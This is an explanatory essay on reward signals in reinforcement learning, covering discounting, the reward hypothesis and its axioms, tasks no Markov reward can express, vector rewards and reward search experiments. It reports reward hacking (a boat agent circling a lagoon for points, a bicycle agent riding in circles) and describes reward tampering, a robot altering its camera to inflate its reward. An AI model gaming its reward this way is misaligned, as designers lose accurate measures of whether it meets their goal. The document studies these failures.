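# Can a reward signal specify what counts as success for an agent in the world?

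## What is a reward signal, and whose success does it measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm makes the behavior that led to high rewards more likely. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play Go and, more recently, to adjust language models after their initial training on text. In nearly all of this work, a person decides beforehand what the reward will measure. Animals also learn by trial and error, but nobody writes a scoring rule for them, and they act on hunger, thirst and pain, which their own bodies produce.

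### The loop of observation, action and reward

The agent is whatever learns and decides, and the environment is everything it interacts with. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment changes, partly in response, and returns a new observation and a reward. Then the cycle repeats. In Cart Pole, one of the field's oldest test problems, a cart carries an upright pole, and the agent must move the cart left and right to keep the pole from falling. The observation gives the position of the cart and the lean of the pole, the action is a push, and the reward amounts to a count of how long the pole has stayed up.

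The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each situation. Learning uses the reward to change the policy. In one simple algorithm, the agent keeps a preference score for each action and takes high-scoring actions more often. After each action, the algorithm compares the reward with the average reward so far. If the reward was above average, the algorithm raises the score of that action and lowers the others. If it was below average, the algorithm lowers the score of that action and raises the others. Suppose two actions are equally likely, the average so far is 4 and the chosen action earns 6. With a step size of 0.1, the score of that action rises by 0.1 × (6 − 4) × 0.5 = 0.1, and the score of the other falls by the same amount. If every reward had been 1,000 higher, the average would also have been 1,000 higher, and the scores would have changed by the same amounts.

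That calculation is the same whatever the 6 stands for. Singh, Lewis and colleagues write in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that rewards throughout reinforcement learning are abstract signals, and that neither the theory nor the algorithms take account of where those signals come from or what they mean.

### Return, discounting and value

Actions often pay off late, so the agent's target is a total over time, the return. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines it as

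G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come.

Suppose an agent acts for three steps and can take one of two routes. Route A gives rewards of 1, 0 and 10, and route B gives 4, 4 and 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, route A has a return of 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1 and route B has 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6, so A is better. With γ = 0.5, A has a return of 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.5 and B has 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, so B is better. Since the rewards are the same in both cases, they don't fully specify what counts as success, and whoever picks the discount factor decides part of it.

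One reason to discount future rewards is that an agent that acts forever could otherwise collect an infinite return, making policies impossible to compare. The other is to encourage the agent to reach rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Murphy also interprets the discount factor as an assumption about lifespan, where the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. An agent that takes ten steps a second with γ = 0.95 is in effect planning for about two seconds.

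Most of the return lies in the future, so many agents work with an estimate of it. The value of a situation is the return an agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. If an agent at a crossroads takes route A half the time and route B half the time, the value of the crossroads (at γ = 0.9) is 8.35. A real agent has to learn such values from experience, and its learned value function can be wrong. Agents that use these estimates choose actions that lead to situations of higher estimated value, so their choices depend directly on the estimates, and the reward affects those choices indirectly, by correcting the estimates. Singh and colleagues compare this with secondary reward in animals, where a neutral stimulus that has regularly come before food becomes rewarding itself.

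### Four things that go by the name of reward

People may use "reward" to mean what an agent's designer wants, the rule the designer writes, the number the agent receives, or what the agent ends up pursuing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives an example of how much these can differ. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers still used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

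The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle there, timing each pass to hit the targets as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

| Term | What it refers to | In CoastRunners |
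| --- | --- | --- |
| Designer's objective | What the people who build the agent want it to achieve | Finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others |
| Reward function | The rule that computes the reward from what happened | The game's scoring rule: points for hitting targets |
| Reward signal | The number the agent receives at each step | The points that came in as the boat circled |
| What the trained agent pursues | Whatever its learned policy steers toward | Uncertain; the visible behavior is circling the three targets |

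The 20 percent figure measures only the agent's reward. The agent did worse by the designer's objective than anyone who crossed the finish line. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns high reward through behavior that defeats the designer's objective.

In this case, the reward function did not match the objective. The game's makers had written the function for human players, most of whom would try to finish the race regardless of the points. OpenAI adopted it as a proxy reward, one that stands in for the objective but can diverge from it. The AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) later described the case as a problem of reward shaping, which means giving some reward along the way to make a task easier to learn. OpenAI's own account is slightly different, because in it the agent trained on the target points alone, with no direct reward for racing.

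The reward signal matched the reward function, since the boat did hit the targets and the game awarded points for them as its rule prescribed. Outside a game, the two can differ. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward function gives one point per clean tile, and a camera counts the clean tiles. A smear on the lens can change the count without changing the floor. If the robot learns to cause such a change itself, that is reward tampering.

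What the trained agent pursues is the hardest of the four to establish. We can see the boat circling, but that it is after points is only a hypothesis, and others fit the same footage. The policy might steer toward anything that looks like a target, whether or not it earns points, or it might be a sequence of turns that happens to work in one lagoon. A high score in training can't distinguish between these explanations, because each would produce one. To tell whether the boat is after points, one would have to watch it on a course where the targets are worth nothing, and OpenAI's post reports no such test.

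### Where the reward comes from

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows the reward coming from the environment to the agent. This is partly a convention. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to set it at will, and anything the agent cannot set at will counts as part of the environment.

The diagram is accurate for Cart Pole, because the code that computes the reward is part of the simulated environment. But people wrote that code after deciding what good balancing was, and Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, concludes that the reward comes from them. *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (2023) similarly argues that if a reward signal conveys what somebody wants, then the two-box diagram leaves out a further agent, the designer. Mathewson does see a practical advantage in keeping the reward outside the agent, because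 researchers can then compare several agents by one fixed standard.

An animal does not fit the diagram well, because all its reward signals arise inside its body. Singh and colleagues address this by dividing the environment in two. The external environment is the world outside the animal's body, and the internal environment is everything inside it except the part that learns and decides. Food is in the external environment, but the reward signal that follows eating arises in the internal one. The mathematics does not change, since the learning part still receives a number from outside itself.

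Rewards differ in what they depend on. A game can award the same ten points for the hundredth hit on a target as for the first. Bread is much more rewarding to a hungry rat than to one that has just eaten, because the reward depends on the rat's state as well as on the bread.

In reinforcement learning, the reward can come from the agent or from its environment. Murphy's overview opens with a diagram in which the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with its goal, and a few pages later gives the standard mathematical model, in which the environment sends the reward. *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it says that organisms produce their rewards internally, while reinforcement learning hands the agent a value fixed in advance, with nothing left for it to interpret.

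Engineers can also make an artificial agent's reward depend on its internal state, as the rat's does. *Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (2023) proposes a reward that depends on how far an agent's internal variables are from a set point, the level the agent acts to restore. The navigation agent in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) has a motivational signal that grows as internal variables such as battery level leave their working range. Someone still had to decide what charge counts as low, so basing the reward on the agent's internal state does not by itself make the standard the agent's own.

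### Embedded agents

Wherever the reward sits in these diagrams, the part of the agent that makes decisions is separate from everything else and exchanges signals with it along fixed arrows. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain what is wrong with this. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, he can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can reach him. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. They call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, so it cannot hold a complete model of that environment. It can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as the things around it.

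Their formal example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, an idealized learner devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can describe, and takes the action with the highest expected sum of rewards. No computer could run AIXI, so it could not be part of any of the computable environments it considers. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI also assumes that nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

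When an agent is part of the physical world, so is its reward signal. AIXI is defined as receiving reward as an input, without any account of the hardware that delivers it. A robot's reward is a number in a memory chip, calculated from a sensor's output, and anything that reaches the chip or the sensor can change it, including the robot's own arm. The robot's memory and policy are also physical and can be changed in the same way.

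The CoastRunners agent was in nearly the same position as Alexei, acting on a game from outside it. It earned points in the way the game awards them but still failed the designer's objective. A reward function can therefore go wrong without embedding, which only adds further ways to fail. Animals are certainly embedded. A drug can dull an animal's hunger without feeding it, and starvation eventually destroys the brain that was learning where to find food.

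### Success by whose standard?

"What counts as success for an agent" has two readings. Engineers usually take it to mean success by the designer's standard. They have an objective for the agent and want to know whether training it on a given reward function would lead it to meet that objective. As the boat example showed, they cannot learn this from the return, because the return is computed from the same reward function they are trying to evaluate. Someone has to watch what the agent does, which in that example meant looking at the boat in the lagoon.

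The question can also be about the agent's own standard of success. An animal has an obvious candidate for one, because it dies if it does not eat and keep warm, whatever anyone else wants from it. The boat has no comparable standard. It caught fire repeatedly, and in training the fire could matter only through its effect on the points. Under a different scoring rule, different behavior would have counted as success for the same boat.

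The animal is a less clear case than it looks, though. Singh and colleagues treat an animal's reward function as selected by evolution for its contribution to reproductive success. On that view, hunger is itself a proxy for reproductive success, which the animal need not care about, and one could argue that natural selection acts as the designer. One could also reply that natural selection has no goals, so only the animal has a stake in the meal.

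Reinforcement learning theory gives little help in deciding whose success a reward measures. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. The formalism includes a reward but doesn't specify whether the standard behind it is the agent's or someone else's.

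## Can a single reward signal express every goal?

OpenAI's boat circled a lagoon because the game's score did not match the objective of racing well. A better scoring rule might have fixed that, and reinforcement learning researchers have mostly taken for granted that a suitable rule exists for any goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis. As Taha quotes it in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. This claim about what rewards can express is separate from the later reward-is-enough hypothesis, which holds that maximizing a reward would also produce intelligence.

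The phrase "well thought of" makes Sutton's sentence too vague to prove or refute. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) replaced each of its phrases with a mathematical assumption and then worked out which goals make the sentence true.

### Goals as preferences over histories

Suppose a robot delivers parcels. Its history is everything it has observed and done so far, in order. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of histories, so the robot's owner might prefer a history in which the parcel arrives dry to one in which it arrives wet. Because chance affects what happens, the ranking also has to cover lotteries over histories, such as an 80 percent chance of a dry parcel and a 20 percent chance of a wet one. The streets and the weather determine which lotteries the robot can bring about, but they are not part of the ranking. The owner prefers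 one policy to another if, from some point onward, it always produces a higher-ranked lottery over histories.

A Markov reward function depends only on the latest transition, meaning one observation and the action that goes with it. The discount factor may vary from one transition to another. The precise form of the reward hypothesis is then that, for every goal, there is a Markov reward function and a discount that rank policies exactly as the goal does.

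This depends on whether the ranking meets five conditions. Four of them come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to describe rational choice under uncertainty.

Under Completeness, given any two lotteries, the owner must either prefer one or be indifferent between them. Indifference means judging them equally good, which is different from having no view. Under Transitivity, an owner who prefers a dry parcel to a wet one and a wet one to a lost one must also prefer a dry one to a lost one, which rules out cycles.

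Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C with the same probabilities. In Bowling and colleagues' example, a person who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to one for a banana or chocolate, however the coin is weighted.

Under continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain. So no outcome can be so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every possible gain.

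Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies these four axioms exactly when one can give each history a number, its utility, such that lotteries with a higher average utility rank higher. These utilities can be turned into a kind of reward. After each step, the agent receives the amount by which that step raised the utility of its history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But this reward may depend on the entire history, so an agent or person with limited memory could not always compute it.

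### The fifth axiom and the theorem

Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference, which means the reward no longer has to depend on the whole history. Suppose a transition t is followed by either history A or history B. The preference between A and B must then be γ(t) times as strong as it would be without t, where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. If A has a utility of 10, B has a utility of 4 and γ(t) is 0.5, the difference of 6 must shrink to 3 when t comes first. The same factor applies to every pair of histories, so an earlier event can weaken later preferences but not reverse them.

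Preferences have no units, so "half as strong" needs a definition, and they define it with lotteries. Write t·A for the history in which t comes first and A follows. The owner must be indifferent between these two:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

When γ(t) = 1, both are fair coin tosses, and under the axiom the owner doesn't mind which of the two histories t delays.

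The theorem is that a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when it has a utility function u, a Markov reward function r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and every history h that follows it. Getting there from the axioms takes only a few lines. Give the empty history, in which nothing happens, a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. Now apply the fifth axiom with h as A and the empty history as B. The two lotteries must have the same average utility, so

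u(t·h)/(1 + γ(t)) = r(t)/(1 + γ(t)) + γ(t)u(h)/(1 + γ(t))

and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives the equation. Applying it again to h, and then to the rest of h, produces a sum of discounted rewards, which is the ordinary return if the discount is the same at every step. Designers usually pick a discount factor separately from the reward. Here the owner's preferences determine it, and they determine the rewards too, apart from the choice of units.

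### When the designer sees more than the agent

So far, the reward has depended only on what the agent observes and does, so the agent could in principle compute it. Bowling and colleagues call such goals subjective. The agent that maximizes the reward is also the one whose preferences count.

In engineering, the preferences usually belong to a designer, who may see things that the agent does not. For example, a cleaning robot with a smeared lens may see a clean floor where its owner sees dirt. A reward computed only from the camera image must be the same for any two floors that produce the same image.

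For these goals, which Bowling and colleagues call objective goals, the histories consist of the designer's observations, and the designer's preferences over those histories have to satisfy the five axioms. The reward is then a function of what the designer sees, and it has to reach the agent as an extra signal. In their version, the designer multiplies each reward by the discounts so far before sending it, so the agent only has to add up what it receives.

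The theorem still applies, but its requirements are harder to meet in practice, because at every step someone or something must observe everything the preferences depend on. If the owner cares about the floor under the sofa but never looks there, a reward based on the owner's observations can't reflect the condition of that floor.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) described a task by behavior instead of outcomes, as a set of acceptable policies, and asked whether some Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. One of their tasks is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. No reward based only on the agent's position and move can express this task.

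A version with two states shows why. An agent alternates between a left room and a right room, pressing button A or B in each. The task is to press the same button in both. Suppose A earns 5 on the left and 1 on the right, while B earns 2 on the left and 4 on the right. Without discounting, pressing either button in both rooms earns 6 per round. But pressing A on the left and B on the right, which fails the task, earns 9.

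Choosing different rewards would not help, because the two mixed policies together use the same four rewards as the two uniform ones, so both pairs have the same combined total. If both uniform policies earn 6, the two mixed policies must earn 12 between them. If neither mixed policy earns more than 6, then both earn exactly 6 and are optimal too.

Abel and colleagues prove this for the mirror-image task, pressing a different button in each room, and show that changing the discount factor or the way the agent moves between rooms wouldn't make the task expressible. They also consider a weaker standard, on which the acceptable policies may earn different amounts as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. The mirror-image task fails this standard too, because two totals can't both exceed two others that have the same sum. Other tasks pass the weaker standard but fail the stricter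 one. If the only unacceptable policy is pressing B in both rooms, a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B gives the acceptable policies 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one 0, but no reward could make the first three totals equal without making the fourth equal too.

To estimate how often no reward can express a task, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 sets for each setting, and checked whether any reward would work for each set. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

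Bowling and colleagues trace the two-room failure to the fifth axiom. The agent should press the same button on the right as it pressed on the left, so changing the first press reverses which button is preferred on the right. The axiom forbids this reversal. They are less troubled by another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which only one of two policies is acceptable even though they differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Both policies produce identical histories, so a goal about outcomes gives no reason to prefer either.

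The usual reply to the two-room example is to add memory. If the state includes a record of the last button pressed, then a reward of 1 for pressing that button again is Markov and expresses the task. If the designer keeps the record, the task becomes an objective goal. One bit of memory is enough here, but the number of possible histories grows quickly when more of the past matters. Twenty presses can form about a million different sequences, and an agent would struggle to learn from a reward function that treated each one differently. Adding memory therefore works well when somebody knows which facts about the past to keep.

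### A limit on expected risk

Adding memory does not let a reward signal express goals that violate Independence. Suppose a foraging robot has three options and should collect as much food as possible while keeping its expected risk at or below 0.1, where risk means the probability of losing the robot.

| Option | Food | Risk | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S: search the safe field | 1 | 0 | Yes |
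| R: search the ravine | 10 | 0.2 | No |
| C: stay in camp | 0 | 0 | Yes |

S ranks above R because R is over the risk limit. If a fair coin toss decides between R and C, the result is 5 food on average at an expected risk of 0.1, which is allowed. If the toss decides between S and C, the result is 0.5 food on average at no risk. The mixture of R and C therefore ranks above the mixture of S and C, although R alone ranks below S. To reproduce this ranking, a utility function would need both u(S) > u(R) and ½u(R) + ½u(C) > ½u(S) + ½u(C). The second inequality simplifies to u(R) > u(S), which contradicts the first, so no utility function can reproduce the ranking, and no reward function can either.

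The best policy within the risk limit is to toss a coin between the safe field and the ravine, which yields 5.5 food on average at a risk of 0.1. A natural way to weight the objectives is to reward the robot with food minus w times risk, but no value of w makes the coin toss the only optimal policy. The safe field scores 1 and the ravine scores 10 − 0.2w. If w is below 45, the robot always goes to the ravine and breaks the limit. If w is above 45, it always goes to the safe field and collects 1. At w = 45, the coin toss is optimal, but so is every other mixture of the two, including going to the ravine every time.

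In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári argues that a fixed reward can't specify a goal that only randomizing policies can meet. With a single reward, some policy that never randomizes is always among the best. He also describes a method that keeps adjusting the reward's weights as the policy changes, so the reward function is no longer fixed. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) extend the negative result to a wider class of goals, which depend on how often the agent is in each situation and include goals with limits.

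One can still ask whether the limit is a sensible goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot stays in camp or goes out. Before the toss, the best plan is to take the ravine if the robot goes out, since the expected risk is only 0.1. If the toss then requires the robot to go out, the ravine carries a risk of 0.2, and the robot should switch to the safe field. What it should do now depends on whether the coin could have landed the other way. Bowling and colleagues allow that someone might reject Independence, but find this consequence much harder to accept.

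The case is strong for one robot but weaker for a company that has 1,000 such robots and can accept losing 100. The company has good reason to send half of them to the ravine, where it expects to lose 100, and half to the safe field. Learning that a particular robot is in the ravine group gives the company no reason to call that robot back.

Goals that penalize variability also violate Independence. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. Suppose the goal is to maximize the average total minus four times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. If the agent remembers the first number, rewarding the opposite choice produces the right behavior. But the reward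 still can't reproduce the goal's whole ranking. A certain total of 1 scores 1 and a certain total of 2 scores 2, but an even chance of either scores 0.5, below both. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues list risk-sensitive goals among those that Independence excludes.

### Do the goals of living things fit the axioms?

Completeness raises a more philosophical problem, which is whether any two options can be compared. *Three Dogmas* gives the example of happiness and justice, which some philosophers think nobody can compare, and the everyday example of a walk on the beach and breakfast. A defender of Completeness could answer that people who can't choose are indifferent, which we can test by slightly improving one option. Someone exactly indifferent between the walk and the breakfast should choose the walk if it comes with a free coffee, so a person who still can't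 choose was not indifferent.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things violate both Completeness and Independence. Against Completeness, they argue that an organism's ultimate goal is to survive long enough to replicate, which is a threshold to pass, not a quantity to maximize. Grass and grasshoppers both pass it, in different niches, and there is no fact about which is better. They conclude that no complete ranking exists for a reward to represent.

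The axiom, though, applies to something else, namely one agent's preferences over its own possible histories.

A grasshopper could have complete preferences even though nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers. A survival threshold, for example, gives a complete but crude ranking, in which all the histories where the animal survives tie and rank above those where it dies. Hamidi and Deacon do suggest that the same open-ended process might occur within a single brain, through selection among patterns of neural activity. That would make the argument apply more directly to individuals, but the mechanism is still hypothetical.

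Their case against Independence is stronger. They argue that bodily variables have lethal limits, so a drive sets a minimum to meet rather than a quantity to maximize. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk below a limit has the same kind of goal as the foraging robot, and its best policy may also be to randomize. They concede that having many drives is not itself a problem, since a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and other drives into one number, and the state can include weights that change with circumstances.

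This follows only if the animal's limit applies to expected risk. A lethal body temperature is a limit on what actually happens, and an ordinary reward can reflect it because an animal that dies collects no further reward. An animal that trades danger against food at a fixed rate satisfies Independence, however deadly the danger. Showing that animals violate Independence would require evidence that they keep their expected risk under a ceiling. Hamidi and Deacon cite neuroscience, such as dopamine neurons that respond to errors about different features, but it concerns how brains compute value, not whether animals limit their expected risk.

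### Several rewards instead of one

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving agents a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective. One reason it gives is that maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives can miss good compromises. Suppose a robot taxi has three policies. The first scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third, a compromise, scores 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always gets 4 and at least one of the extremes gets 5 or more, so no weights make the compromise win. Tossing a coin between the extremes would average 5 and 5, but every trip would be either dangerous or slow.

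A designer who knows the right trade-off can combine the two scores into a single number with a different formula, such as taking the lower of the two, so that the compromise ranks highest. That number depends on the totals for the whole trip, so this fix also requires memory.

Strict priorities are harder to express with a single reward. If any gain in safety, however small, outranks any gain in speed, then no gamble between a fast safe trip and an unsafe one is exactly as good as a slow safe trip, so Continuity fails. When there are only a few possible outcomes, a very large weight on safety leads to the same choices. But the smaller the differences in safety, the larger the weight must be, and if the differences can be arbitrarily small, no weight is large enough.

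Vamplew and colleagues also give a practical reason to keep a separate reward for each objective. An agent that receives only the total can't tell how much of it came from each objective, so it has to learn again when the priorities change. With separate numbers, it can learn in advance how to act under other priorities.

Vector rewards can also express more than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, has a vector reward that characterizes it. The two-room task illustrates how this can work. Let the first number be +1 for pressing A on the left and −1 for pressing A on the right, and let the second number be the reverse. The agent succeeds if neither total is negative. Pressing the same button in both rooms makes both totals 0, so the agent succeeds, but pressing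 A in only one room makes one of the totals −1, so it fails.

The vector specified what counts as success only when combined with a rule about the totals. An agent has to choose one action, so something must decide between conflicting objectives. Defenders of a single reward can argue that whatever rule decides is the real objective, and that a single reward can express it if the rule satisfies the five axioms. Bowling and colleagues note that the extra expressive power of vectors requires breaking at least one axiom. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether it is reasonable to want a strict priority on safety or a ceiling on expected risk.

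Other ways of specifying goals also have gaps. In temporal logic, for instance, a goal is a formula such as "reach the door and never touch the lava." *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that temporal logic and Markov rewards can each express some rankings of policies that the other cannot.

### From an existence proof to a reward function

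Even when a goal satisfies all five axioms, someone has to find the reward. Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that sorts very short histories from worst to best, finds the gamble between the worst and the best that is exactly as good as each history, and calculates rewards and discounts from the probabilities in these gambles. The work grows only slightly faster than the number of possible transitions. But a camera with 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different images, and somebody would have to judge them all. The algorithm also assumes a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms and who can report them accurately.

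Abel, Dabney and colleagues developed algorithms that take an environment and a list of acceptable policies, and either return a suitable reward function or report that none exists. They tested one on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a floor on which the agent sometimes slipped sideways. Under both acceptable policies, the agent took extreme care near the fire. An agent trained with the computed reward soon learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent learned more slowly and ended up behaving slightly differently. The method works, but the designer must know how the agent should behave in every cell before training starts.

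The designer must also know the environment. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. A goal stated as a ranking of histories avoids this problem because the ranking is the same in every environment, but the designer then has to rank histories that nobody has yet seen.

Examples of good behavior do not identify the reward either, because every policy is optimal if the reward is always zero (Abel and Herrmann, *Reward*, 2025). *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) takes a more modest approach. The designer first chooses a list of reward terms and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The designer then says which behavior is better in each of a series of pairs. Each answer rules out some weights, leaving a range that fits all the answers. No weights in that range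 will produce the compromise taxi unless one of the terms already measures the balance between safety and speed.

Expressive power may not be the main reason for using rewards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that much of the history of rewards has more to do with how well they suit computation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's true reward function is too complex to write down exactly, so in practice the agent optimizes a proxy.

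## How do designers choose a reward function, and does the result match what they wanted?

Most designers choose a reward by trial and error rather than deriving it from a ranking of histories. They write a reward, train an agent on it, and change the reward if they don't like what the agent does. To do this they need a way to judge the agent other than the reward, such as counting the parcels it delivers. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) turned this into a formal problem. They call the separate measure fitness and ask which reward produces the fittest agent.

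### Searching for the best reward

The problem starts from an agent with a fixed learning algorithm, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments and a fitness function F. To test a candidate r, one puts the agent in a randomly chosen environment, lets it learn from r for a whole lifetime, and gives the resulting history h the score F(h). The optimal reward function is

r* = the r with the highest average F(h)

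where the average is over environments and chance events. The agent learns only from r and never receives F, and r* need not resemble F at all.

Singh and colleagues tried this in a 6 × 6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. One corner has food and another has water, and the corners change from one lifetime to the next. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After the agent drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

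The candidate rewards depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so each consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1. The researchers tried 3,240 of them over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The obvious choice is to reward the agent for not being hungry and give it zero otherwise, as the fitness function does. Agents with this reward did very poorly. Allowing any two values, one for hungry and one for not hungry, worked better, but many rewards that also depended on thirst did better still. This one won:

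| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower per step when the agent is thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed the best one that ignored thirst penalized thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Under some other reward functions, the agent was free of thirst much more of the time but ate too little.

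Penalizing thirst helps because the agent's lifetime is finite. With a reward for food alone, the learning algorithm would in theory eventually discover that drinking makes later meals possible. The penalty gives an immediate signal about a benefit that otherwise comes only many steps later. Designers can include it in the reward because water is useful in every version of this world. The water's location varies, so the agent has to learn it.

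In a second experiment, two boxes held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it one step after opening the box. In one condition, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 rewards penalized hunger less when a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents with this reward opened boxes for 10,000 steps without finding food, which a psychologist might have called play, and were ready when the food appeared.

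These searches tested every candidate reward, which is feasible only in tiny simulated worlds. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) still uses the method. It tested 312,130 candidate rewards for 300 lifetimes each, or about 94 million lifetimes for one kind of environment.

### Why a limited agent may need a different objective

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that giving an agent a reward different from the designer's objective helps because agents are limited. They test this with a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

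The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, but the next worm may be eight steps away. If the bird plans only three steps ahead and gets a reward only for worms, in many places no action looks better than any other, and it moves at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. The bonus is near 1 for an action the bird hasn't taken there for a long time, so the bird searches the corridors systematically.

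They then looked for the best mix of worms and bonus at each planning depth. In some cases, the mix helped as much as letting the bird plan two steps further ahead. The mix made no difference at depth 0, where the bird ignores rewards altogether, or at depth 8, where it can already plan a route to any worm.

The gain was larger in a version where the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could see a worm only when standing on it. The bird ate almost no worms when its reward was the designer's objective, 0.006 per step when it moved at random, and 0.0745 per step with the best mix as its reward. A bird that could also keep track of where it had already looked would have eaten 0.1153 per step.

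The best mix gave a weight of 0.147 to worms and 0.989 to the bonus, so a long-neglected action earned nearly seven times as much as a worm. That suits a bird that can't see worms. If the designer later improved its eyesight but left the reward unchanged, the bird might keep searching the corridors instead of going straight to its food. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a separate reward, and that the benefit shrinks as agents improve. How well a reward works therefore depends partly on the agent, so a designer who upgrades the agent should check the reward again.

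Some of these rewards work in more than one situation. In another pair of experiments, the agent's model of the world failed in certain cells. In the first world, the agent couldn't tell two dark cells apart, and in the second, a fan blew it backwards. A penalty for entering places where its predictions kept failing made it walk around them. With the same rounded weights in both worlds, the agent averaged 0.0896 worms per step in the first, against a near-optimal 0.0903, and 0.0801 in the second, against 0.0826. When rewarded with the designer's own objective, it averaged 0.0138 and 0.0335.

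### Shaping without changing the goal

The thirst penalty and the bonus for neglected actions are both forms of reward shaping, which can go badly wrong. In a well-known case from 1998, an agent learning to steer a bicycle to a goal got a reward for moving closer to it. It learned to ride in circles, collecting reward on each approach without ever reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward, which the lecture notes *Inverse RL* write as

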